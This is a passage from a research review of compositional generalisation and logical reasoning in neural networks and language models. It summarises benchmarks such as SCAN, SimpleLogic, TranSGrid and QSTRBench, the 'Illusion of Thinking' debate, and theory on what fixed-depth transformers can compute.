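In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) treat SCAN as a task that language models could already solve with the right prompts, and extend the method to CFQ. They prompt the model to break a question into phrases, use those phrases to choose relevant worked examples, then have the model build the query piece by piece. For the SCAN command "jump around left twice", this would mean translating "jump around left" first and then repeating the result. The method set a new record on CFQ with 1% of the training data that earlier systems used.

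Given these results, the claim that neural networks can't do such tasks is no longer supported. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the people who wrote the prompts supplied the plan for breaking the problem into parts, much as the designers of module networks supplied the layout.

### Practising on invented languages

In 2017 Lake and Baroni had suggested another way forward, which was to train a network on many small worlds with similar rules, so that it would have to learn what the worlds share. Their 2023 paper in *Nature*, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did this with a transformer. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, and Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, describe how it works. Each training episode has its own invented language:

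1. The program assigns meanings to made-up words. In one episode, "dax" might stand for a green circle, "zup" for a red circle, and "fep" for showing the thing before it three times.
2. The network receives study examples with their answers: "dax" is a green circle, "dax fep" is three green circles, and "zup" is a red circle.
3. It also receives a query, "zup fep", whose answer is three red circles.
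4. Training adjusts the network according to its error on the query. The network also has to reproduce the answers to the study examples, as a supporting exercise.
5. The next episode gives the words new meanings.

The meaning of "dax" changes between episodes, so memorising that it is a green circle is useless. A general procedure for working out meanings from the examples and recombining them helps in every episode. After training on 100,000 such languages, the network could interpret new instructions in languages that were not in its training.

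According to Mondorf and colleagues, networks trained this way were about as systematic as people on the same kind of task. The resemblance was partly deliberate, because Lake and Baroni added errors to the training data to mimic the biases people show when they learn such languages. The network's human-like mistakes are therefore weak evidence that it learns as people do.

The main objection is that meta-learning removes what makes SCAN hard, which is that its test problems are out-of-distribution. In meta-learning, each invented language counts as one example, and a new language is drawn from the same distribution as the first 100,000. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) sets out the argument that networks like these never generalise outside their training distribution and so fail to explain how people do it. Every training episode also uses the same task as the test. On this view, the designers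 have moved the built-in structure from the network into the training data.

One reply, which Mondorf and colleagues cite from 2025 work by Irie and others, is that networks must get the chance to practise skills such as handling new combinations. People arguably get this practice too, since a child keeps meeting new words and has to use them in new sentences. But if they are right, learning a task with systematic rules is not enough to make a network systematic, and the training has to reward the skill directly. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds are systematic at all, so they would then ask where people's training comes from.

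### The same method on spatial puzzles

Mondorf and colleagues tested whether the method works outside language. Their puzzles show coloured objects on a 10 × 10 grid before and after a change. In one puzzle, objects of a certain shape rotate clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects next to a certain marker grow to the left. Twelve study examples show each change alone twice and each pair of changes together twice. The query object has that shape and colour and is next to the marker, so all three changes apply to it at once.

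The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, and the sets of three changes in the test never occur as answers in training. For example, a network might train on moving, rotating and reflecting an object, then be tested on moving, rotating and extending one. Mondorf and colleagues also ran an easier version whose study examples show the full combination three times. The table gives the percentage of grids with every cell correct.

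| System | Full combination shown | Only its parts shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| Winner of the 2024 ARC Prize (8 billion parameters) | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| The same, after further training on the test puzzles' study examples | – | 78.2 |
| Meta-learning (5.7 million parameters) | 99.9 | 78.3 |

The ARC Prize is a contest for solving grid puzzles of this kind. Its 2024 winner was tuned for these puzzles but failed when it was shown only the parts. It matched the small network after its own form of practice. The three general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

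Over four divisions of the data, the small network averaged 86.7%. Without the exercise of copying the study answers, it scored 69.1%. Removing the examples of single changes lowered the score to 75.3%, but removing the examples of pairs lowered it to 21.0%. So the network did well when it could add one more change to a pair it had just seen, but rarely managed to combine three separate changes, which is a narrower ability than one would assume from the 86.7% average. The objection about practice also applies here, since the test puzzles have the same format as the training puzzles and only the particular sets of changes are new.

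### When more data and bigger networks are enough

If special training can produce systematic generalisation, ordinary training on a larger scale might too. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, using the simplest kind of network, which only passes numbers through a few layers.

They built each task from a few modules, which are tables of weights. The modules are scaled and added together to give the weights of a tiny network. The network being trained receives an input and a description of the task, and has to produce the output that the tiny network would give. Choosing 3 of 16 modules gives 560 possible selections, and choosing 6 of 32 gives 906,192, so memorising them all soon becomes impractical.

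Training on more tasks made the networks better at tasks they had not been trained on. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better when there was enough data, even though they have more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With 16 modules, the scores on new tasks were between 0.95 and 1.00, whether the task was described by a list of modules, a sentence or a set of examples.

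They also proved that a network can approximate any task of this type with a number of units proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising takes exponentially more. This may explain why training tends to reach the general solution. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find that solution, and Mejri's exact solution for rules without variables illustrates that it may not.

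The result depends on what the training tasks cover:

- Every module has to appear in training, and modules that appear only rarely lower the score. It does no harm if some modules are especially common.
- No group of modules may appear only among themselves. If modules 1 to 3 never occur together with modules 4 to 6, different sets of modules fit the training data equally well. Reasoning shortcuts arose in the same way when training paired the digit 1 only with 4, and 2 only with 3.

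Redhardt and colleagues also found that, in networks that generalised, a weighted sum of the internal activity was enough to recover which modules a task used. Recovery worked less well in networks that generalised less well. Smolensky had shown that a network can store the parts of a structure in recoverable form, and here training produced such a form without anyone designing it. In four image generators, how well this recovery worked was also related, though less closely, to how often each model correctly drew scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes.

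Other experiments also indicate that the variety of the data matters more than its amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately for image networks and found that variety drives generalisation to new combinations. On extended versions of CFQ, *-CFQ* (2020) reports that more training questions kept helping, but new combinations remained a challenge at every training-set size. In SCAN, training on a few more combinations with "jump" helped networks handle new ones, whereas thousands of repetitions of the bare command had not. This finding is hard to apply to real data, because nobody knows the full list of parts or can check that training covers them. Redhardt and colleagues used only artificial data in their scaling experiments for that reason.

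### When the parts interfere with each other

In SCAN, "twice" does the same thing to every command, but the parts of many real problems affect one another. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces TranSGrid, a test built around such interactions. The network sees two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must write a sequence of moves that turns the first into the second. A move shifts a row or column, swaps two neighbouring rows or columns, or rotates a 2 × 2 block. Any sequence that works counts as correct.

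Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million boards with solutions of one to nine moves. An ordinary test set came from the same generator as the training boards but had solutions of up to 12 moves. The TranSGrid set has the same range of lengths as the ordinary test set, but many of its solutions contain patterns of three to five moves that largely cancel out and leave only a few digits out of place. The table shows the percentage of boards solved by each of three networks.

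| Parameters | Ordinary test | TranSGrid, all | 1–4 moves | 5–8 moves | 9–12 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 million | 25.8 | 16.1 | 46.6 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 11.1 million | 71.3 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 5.4 |
| 88.4 million | 79.6 | 55.3 | 95.9 | 54.3 | 15.8 |

The 15.8% result on the hardest part reflects the difficulty of both new combinations and longer solutions, because three of its four solution lengths are longer than any in training. The 54.3% result on solutions of five to eight moves is better evidence about new combinations, since those lengths appeared in training and the larger networks did well on them in the ordinary test.

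Two variants help locate the problem. The largest network solved 78.4% when the moves acted on separate parts of the board and so couldn't interfere, and 65.3% when it received every move except the last. Qi and colleagues say that both variants bring performance back to roughly the level of the ordinary test. The second does so only if the network gets eight attempts and needs just one to work, which raises its score to 78.4%.

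TranSGrid also requires search, not only recombination. Someone can know what any sequence of turns does to a Rubik's cube without being able to solve it. These transformers had to write their moves directly, with no space to work out intermediate boards. They could therefore fail even if they had learned every move and how moves combine.

The networks were also small and trained from scratch on this one task. The largest had about a ninetieth of the parameters of the ARC Prize winner. Every increase in size raised the overall score, and the last, from 59 to 88.4 million parameters, still added five points. The experiment shows that small transformers given ordinary training were far from reliable when moves interfered. It can't show where the improvement would stop, or how well a large language model that can write out intermediate steps would do.

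### Small networks and frontier models on one test

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) tests small and large models on sequences of transformations applied to objects on a grid. The transformations are drawn from a set of 28, such as rotating, cropping or duplicating, and the network must draw the result. In one experiment, four networks of about a million parameters were trained on single transformations and some pairs. They drew 17–81% of the grids correctly for familiar pairs, but only 0–0.1% for new pairs of the same transformations. On sequences of three, they scored 4–8%. When the transformation stayed the same but the grid held more objects than in training, they scored 79–90%.

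A larger network or more training examples didn't help much. But the extra examples were new grids for the same sequences of transformations, and Uselis and colleagues found that this kind of growth matters less.

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave frontier language models a version of the task with five worked examples in the prompt. When the transformations were named, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, solved 39 and 35 of 50 problems in two tests where the combination had appeared in the examples. It solved 14 and 11 of 50 in two tests where the combination was new, and 24 of 50 in a test where the new sequence was longer than any in the examples. OpenAI's older o3 solved 4, 0 and 6 of 50 in those last three tests.

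They conclude that scale alone does not solve the task. Gemini 3 Pro did lose more than half its score on new pairs, but it still got 11 to 14 answers right, while the small networks got none. Newer models have also appeared since. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, each tried once. The "new" combinations may also have appeared in Gemini's training data, as they may have for the language models that write visual programs.

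## Do language models deduce, or exploit patterns in the puzzles?

A program can generate new logic problems in English, compute their answers and control how many steps each requires. Because the problems are new, they partly avoid the uncertainty about what a large language model has already seen in training. Researchers first tried such problems on small transformers pretrained on ordinary text.

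### Rules in plain English

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) gave a transformer a short list of facts and rules and asked whether a statement follows from them. One list contains "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". "Bob is green" is therefore true, and its proof has depth two because it applies two rules. Any statement without a proof counts as false. The facts and rules change from problem to problem, so the transformer has to apply whatever rules it receives.

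The systems, called RuleTakers, started from RoBERTa, a transformer already trained on general text. Clark and colleagues trained versions on questions of different depths and tested each on questions up to depth five. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Depth of question | Trained on depth 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
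| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the much lower scores probably come from versions that mostly look facts up. If the rules imply that Bob is green but the list doesn't state it, such a system would call "Bob is green" false and "Bob is not green" true, and get both wrong. By contrast, the version trained up to depth three handled depths four and five almost perfectly. RuleTakers also scored above 90% on five of six sets of hand-written problems.

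Clark and colleagues concluded that transformers can act as limited "soft theorem provers". They left open whether the models were actually reasoning, and claimed only that the models' answers reliably matched those of a formal reasoner.

### The same logic, sampled two ways

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested the claim on a simpler kind of problem called SimpleLogic. Each problem describes one person, Alice, using 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad". Proofs have a depth of at most six.

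They first showed that BERT, a transformer from 2018, has enough capacity for the task. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer arranges the text, each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining, and the last layer also reads off the answer. This version solved every problem up to depth ten. They still had to test whether training would lead BERT to such a solution.

They then generated 560,000 problems with each of two methods. The rule-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The label-first method sets at random which statements will be true, then picks facts and rules consistent with that. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but with different probabilities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by depth.

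| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The rules of logic are the same in both sets of problems, so a model that had learned forward chaining would do well on both. The label-first model failed more clearly, answering 99% of depth-six label-first problems correctly but only 67% of rule-first problems that need a single step. Its errors therefore can't come from a limit on how many steps it can perform.

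A model trained on both sets together scored high on both. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the label-first method slightly, so that more conclusions had several proofs, accuracy at depth six fell to 55%. RuleTaker's deeper questions came from the same generator as its training questions, so its success on them doesn't rule out a similar weakness.

### How a puzzle gives its answer away

Adding a rule to a problem can make more statements provable but never fewer. A randomly chosen statement is therefore more likely to be true when there are many rules. In the rule-first set, the answer is "true" for 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of problems with 80. A model can score well on the larger problems by counting rules.

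Other statistics also help predict the answer. More facts make "true" more likely, while longer rules make it less likely, because every condition has to hold. These patterns follow from logic itself, so writing the problems carefully doesn't prevent them. But their strength depends on the generator, so a model that relies on them fails on problems from a different generator.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the clue in the number of rules. For each number of rules, they discarded problems until half of the remaining answers were "true". Of 2,322 problems with 80 rules, this leaves only 339. To end up with the same number of problems of every size, they had to generate ten times as many as before, and they balanced only problems with up to 80 rules. Training on the balanced set raised accuracy on label-first problems of depth six from 57% to 68%. The clue had therefore hindered learning,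 but even after its removal the model got 32% of these problems wrong.

Combining clues makes the problem much harder. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", balancing them requires generating about 0.5 / (1 − p) times as many:

- With 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers are "true", and the generator has to produce about 5.5 times as many problems.
- If the rules also have a certain average length, the share is 97.5% and the factor is 20.
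- If there are also exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and the factor is 55.6.

Nobody can list every such combination, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing them all is infeasible. This is a strong reason not to expect a model to learn logic just by matching answers on random problems. It is weaker evidence about later language models, which have much more varied training and can write out intermediate steps.

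### Following one path or several

Reasoning models are language models trained, mainly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) tested them on problems about regions of space and intervals of time. The prompt contained a complete table of how relations combine, so the models didn't have to learn any rules.

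These puzzles are difficult because combining two facts often leaves several possibilities. Exactly one of eight relations holds between any two regions. If region A touches B from outside and B partly overlaps C, five relations between A and C remain possible. A may be separate from C, touch it from outside, partly overlap it, lie inside it and touch its edge, or lie inside it without touching its edge. Suppose a second chain of facts shows that A either partly overlaps C or contains it. Only partial overlap fits both chains, so it is the answer. A solver has to follow every path between the two regions, list the possibilities each path allows, and compare the lists.

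OpenAI's o3-mini did well when there was a single path. The table shows its percentage of correct answers on nine-step paths, with 50 problems per score.

| Paths to combine | Regions | Time intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78 |
| 2 | 48 | 44 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 7.7 |

The other reasoning models tested were small (7 and 14 billion parameters) and scored close to chance on most problems. The share of paths covered by their chains of thought shrank rapidly as the number of paths grew. Language models without a reasoning stage also did little better than guessing, except on the easiest problems.

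Extra training helped the ordinary models, partly because they learned a shortcut. If every link in a path is "equals" except one, that one relation is the answer, and no other path matters. After training on 57,600 small problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters was tested on a sample of harder region problems. It found all ten "equals" answers but none of the 17 answers in which one region lies inside another without touching its edge. On problems of the same difficulty, o3-mini had some correct answers for almost every type of relation but a perfect score on none.

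Qwen2.5 had learned which answers are easy to spot, whereas Khalid and colleagues argue that o3-mini was applying the table, with errors, and struggled when it had to combine paths. Specialised neurosymbolic systems solve these problems almost perfectly, even though they have to learn the table from examples.

### Newer models on space and time

In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) gave 32 language models 1,806 questions about nine systems of spatial and temporal relations, including the two in the o3-mini test. The questions ask a model to reverse a relation, combine two relations, or name the relations that could come next if the objects moved or changed shape. The model must name every correct relation and no others.

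Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. GPT-5.2 answered at least 192 of the 195 questions about time intervals correctly in each of three runs. GPT-5 averaged about 75 out of 80 on the eight region relations, and 13 of its 14 errors concerned which relation could come next. There were almost no errors in combining relations, the step that every longer deduction depends on.

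Each question requires only one combination, so the result does not show how newer models would handle several long paths. GPT-5.2 was also less reliable on a rarer system with 22 relations, which distinguishes regions that lie in the hollow of another. It scored 78% on that system and answered only 67% of the questions correctly in all three runs.

Published papers contain many of these tables, so a model might recall them. Cohn and Blackwell checked this with the older reasoning model o1 by renaming the relations. When they swapped the names of the eight region relations, o1 still scored 80%, so it was using the definitions in the prompt. It scored 81% when the prompt gave no definitions, so it could also rely on memory. Its score fell to 53% when the relations had nonsense names and simple text diagrams in place of descriptions.

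Scores also depended heavily on how much a model wrote before answering. GPT-5.1 scored 22%, while GPT-5 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 89% on its default setting. GPT-5.1 adjusts how much it reasons based on the question, and here it wrote an average of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, compared with 1,845 for GPT-5.2.

### Longer chains of directions

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of problem length. Each problem describes a walk on a grid in sentences such as "XIC is placed on the top of XAL", then asks for the direction from one point to another. To answer, a model has to add up the steps. If B is one step right of A and C is one step above B, then C is to the upper right of A. There are eight possible answers, so guessing scores about 12.5%. An exact solver confirmed that every problem has one correct answer.

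The sentences came in random order, and the prompt included five solved examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Steps | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 60 | 67 | 83 |
| 5 | 29 | 62 | 65 |
| 10 | 21 | 34 | 52 |
| 20 | 15 | 14 | 36 |
| 50 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but their accuracy dropped sharply by 50 steps and was close to chance at 100. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

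When the sentences followed the path, o4-mini scored 80% on ten-step problems and 69% on fifty-step problems. When they were shuffled, it scored 65% and 16%. The recurrent networks on CLUTRR were also sensitive to sentence order. Having to search for the next fact may explain more of the failures than the spatial reasoning does. GPT-4o, for example, got about 90% of ten-step problems right when it only had to translate the sentences for an exact solver.

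McPheat and colleagues also replaced the direction words with invented ones, such as "writent" for "right". The models had to infer the meanings by comparing two versions of each example story, so the task tested learning new words as well as logic. On single-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 37% and o4-mini's from 99% to 51%. Invented names for the points made little difference, which suggests that the models treated those names as interchangeable labels.

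### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made the best-known case that reasoning models break down on longer problems in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 255 for eight. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one.

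Shojaee and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it is based on. They also tested o3-mini. They used 25 attempts for each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds solved none of the large ones.

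The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed, the chains became shorter, although the models were far from their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning, and reported that giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, raised several objections:

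- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, but the models still scored zero for failing.
- A long solution is not necessarily a hard one. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move. In another puzzle, which involved restacking blocks, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than the valid solution that the checker accepted.
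- The models may have cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop to avoid a long answer.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were nearly always right, in under 5,000 tokens.

The objection about River Crossing is decisive for those puzzles, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes it too. The length limit explains much less. At about ten tokens per move, eight disks need 2,550 tokens, yet most models' accuracy had already fallen sharply at about that size. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and therefore relies on the claim that models stopped early.

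The program test is weak evidence in the other direction. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models had probably seen its solution many times. A model that knew the rule exactly could still fail to carry it out. If it wrote each token correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get through 2,550 tokens without a mistake only about 8% of the time.

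The original experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out several hundred correct moves, but the experiment can't show whether they failed to grasp the rule or made mistakes applying it. It also can't show how later models would perform.

### Right answers with unsound steps

Most scores in these tests depend only on the final answer or the list of moves, although Shojaee and colleagues also checked the solutions that models tried out in their chains of thought. Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles also usually rewards only the final answer, since a program can easily check it. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) examined whether the reasoning improves along with the answers.

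They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on 769 logic problems in which the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. One version received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Another used their own method, PRoSFI, which also checks the steps:

1. The model explains each step in words and adds a short record in logical notation. The record gives the conclusion, the rule it used and the earlier statements it relied on.
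2. A theorem prover checks separately whether each conclusion follows from those statements.
3. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, but only 0.3 if the answer is right and some step fails.

A third version had to write complete proofs in Lean. The table gives the percentage of hard problems answered correctly, and the percentage answered correctly with valid reasoning. An additional set of 128 problems was harder than any in training.

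| Training | Hard, answer correct | Hard, reasoning also valid | Extra, answer correct | Extra, reasoning also valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 9.0 | – | – |
| Reward for answers only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Rewarding answers alone doubled the number of correct answers, but about three quarters of those rested on faulty reasoning. With only two possible answers, a bad argument reaches the correct one half the time by luck and earns the same reward as a good argument. PRoSFI gave slightly more correct answers and far more valid arguments. Requiring complete Lean proofs didn't bring the same improvement, because a model this small rarely wrote one that passed the checker.

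The percentages are approximate because a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was valid. It may also approve clearly separated steps more readily than loose prose, which would favour PRoSFI. But its verdicts agreed much more closely with the prover's checks than with whether the answers were correct, so the judge alone is unlikely to explain the large gap.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Bob would be a knight. But then his statement would be true, and Ann would be a knight too, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight, and since she tells the truth, Bob is a knave.

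Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight. The models were trained on puzzles with three to seven people. The table shows how they did on some of those sizes and on puzzles with eight people.

| Training | Measure | 3 people | 5 people | 7 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answers only | Answer correct | 99.8 | 98.1 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
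| Reward for answers only | Reasoning also valid | 68.6 | 61.8 | 53.9 | 47.9 |
| PRoSFI | Answer correct | 99.3 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 97.4 |
| PRoSFI | Reasoning also valid | 90.3 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 80.9 |

Both methods carried over to puzzles with eight people, only one more than in training. Valid reasoning was more common on these puzzles than on the true-or-false problems, perhaps because a faulty argument seldom reaches the right answer by luck when there are many possible answers. Even so, with rewards for answers alone, the share of puzzles with valid reasoning fell by 21 points between three and eight people, while the share of correct answers fell by less than six points.

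Chen and colleagues trained separate models for the two kinds of problem. Their results therefore show how well training on small puzzles carries over to somewhat larger ones of the same kind, but not whether a model that learns to reason soundly about knights and knaves also reasons soundly about other kinds of problem.

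## Why do long chains of inference fail, and do written steps help?

A long deduction can fail for two reasons, even when a model has learned every rule it needs. Each step carries a small risk of error, and the risks accumulate. A transformer that answers immediately is also limited to as many rounds of computation as it has layers. Writing out the steps removes this limit, but each written step is another chance to make a mistake.

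### How small errors compound

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that checks its work can notice a mistake and go back, which makes long chains more reliable than the formula predicts. But the error rate can also rise as the text gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models, including on tasks that require tracking a changing state, and found that unaided accuracy fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps. With a constant error rate, a model that succeeds half the time at 25 steps would succeed a quarter of the time at 50. Yiu's error formula includes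 a squared term, and if the logarithm of accuracy fell with the square of the length, the model would succeed only 6% of the time at 50 steps.

On one of the tests, models that could use tools scored 76–94%, while models that relied on written reasoning scored 17–42%. Training on solutions of the ideal length added less than three points, which Yiu takes as a sign that the design of transformers limits their performance. A result from one kind of extra training is weak evidence for such a limit, and newer models may stay accurate for more steps. The advantage of tools is easier to explain, because ordinary code makes almost no errors at each step, so errors don't build up over a long chain.

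### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Each layer of a transformer works on the results of the layers below it, so an operation that depends on another has to happen in a later layer. The BERT model whose weights Zhang and colleagues set by hand used one layer for each round of forward chaining, so its number of layers limited the depth of the proofs it could handle.

Some chains need fewer rounds than they have links. With eight family relations in a row, a network can combine neighbouring pairs to get four, combine those to get two, and then combine the last two. This takes three rounds instead of seven, and 1,000 relations would take ten. No such shortcut is known for general forward chaining, because a rule with several conditions cannot apply until all of them are proved.

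*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) made the limit precise. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a constant-depth threshold circuit can reproduce whatever the transformer computes before it writes its first word. Such a circuit consists of gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are on, and it gets wider with longer inputs but not deeper.

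Forward chaining on rules without variables is P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Complexity theorists generally believe that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot solve such problems, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do forward chaining on rule lists of every length in a single pass, however well it is trained. This result does not determine the length at which a particular model will fail.

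Written steps remove this limit. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer of constant size can solve arithmetic problems and systems of linear equations by writing out the derivation. Without the written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, again under an unproven but widely held assumption.

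Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved more generally that a transformer of constant depth can, with T written steps, solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The transformer writes the output of one gate at a time. Each gate needs only the outputs of a few earlier gates, which the model can look up in its own text, so no single step requires much depth. Similarly, a model that has written "Bob is rough" needs only one more rule to conclude that Bob is green.

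These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A similar limit applies to Mejri's exact solution for rules without variables. Li and colleagues' result also allows different weights for each input length, so it doesn't show that one trained network will handle longer problems. It also assumes that the model writes every step correctly, so it doesn't account for errors that compound across steps.

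### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjecture that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs than it was trained on if a short program in the language RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language whose commands mirror the operations of a transformer, such as finding earlier positions that match the current one. For example, RASP-L limits arithmetic on positions.

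A transformer can copy a list by finding the item it has just written in the original list and writing the one that follows. This works at any length if no item repeats. But in the list 4, 7, 2, 7, 9, the number 7 is followed once by 2 and once by 9, so the look-up is ambiguous. In experiments, small transformers generalised to longer lists when every item was different but not when items repeated.

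Models also failed at ordinary addition and at parity, which asks whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Performance on both improved greatly when Zhou and colleagues changed the format so that each step became a simple look-up. On this account, written steps help with longer problems only if each step works the same way at any length.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. This learner always picks the simplest transformer, by a particular measure, that fits all the training inputs. For tasks in a defined class, it handles inputs of every length once the training inputs are long enough. The theorem does not guarantee this for gradient descent, but membership in the class did predict which tasks small transformers could extend to longer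 inputs.

### Long training and held-out facts

Those theories concern problems whose facts are all in the input. A language model also stores facts in its weights. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied whether a transformer can combine stored facts without writing anything down, in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. In their example of composition, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born.

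The researchers invented 2,000 individuals and 200 relations, with 20 random facts about each individual, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on 273,600 two-step conclusions, all drawn from 95% of the facts. The model saw the other 5%, the held-out facts, only individually. The test used new two-step conclusions, some drawn from the 95% and others from the held-out facts.

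After about 14,000 training steps, the transformer got more than 99% of the training data right but had never scored above 9.2% on new conclusions from the 95%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after about 50 times as many steps, the score on these conclusions was close to 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. On conclusions from the held-out facts, accuracy stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

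In a second task, the transformer had to compare two individuals, for instance by age. It again generalised only after very long training, but this time it also succeeded on the held-out facts.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues examined the networks' internal activity in two ways. They read a middle layer as if it were the last, which shows the answer the network ranks highest at that point. They also replaced part of the activity with activity from a different question and checked whether the answer changed.

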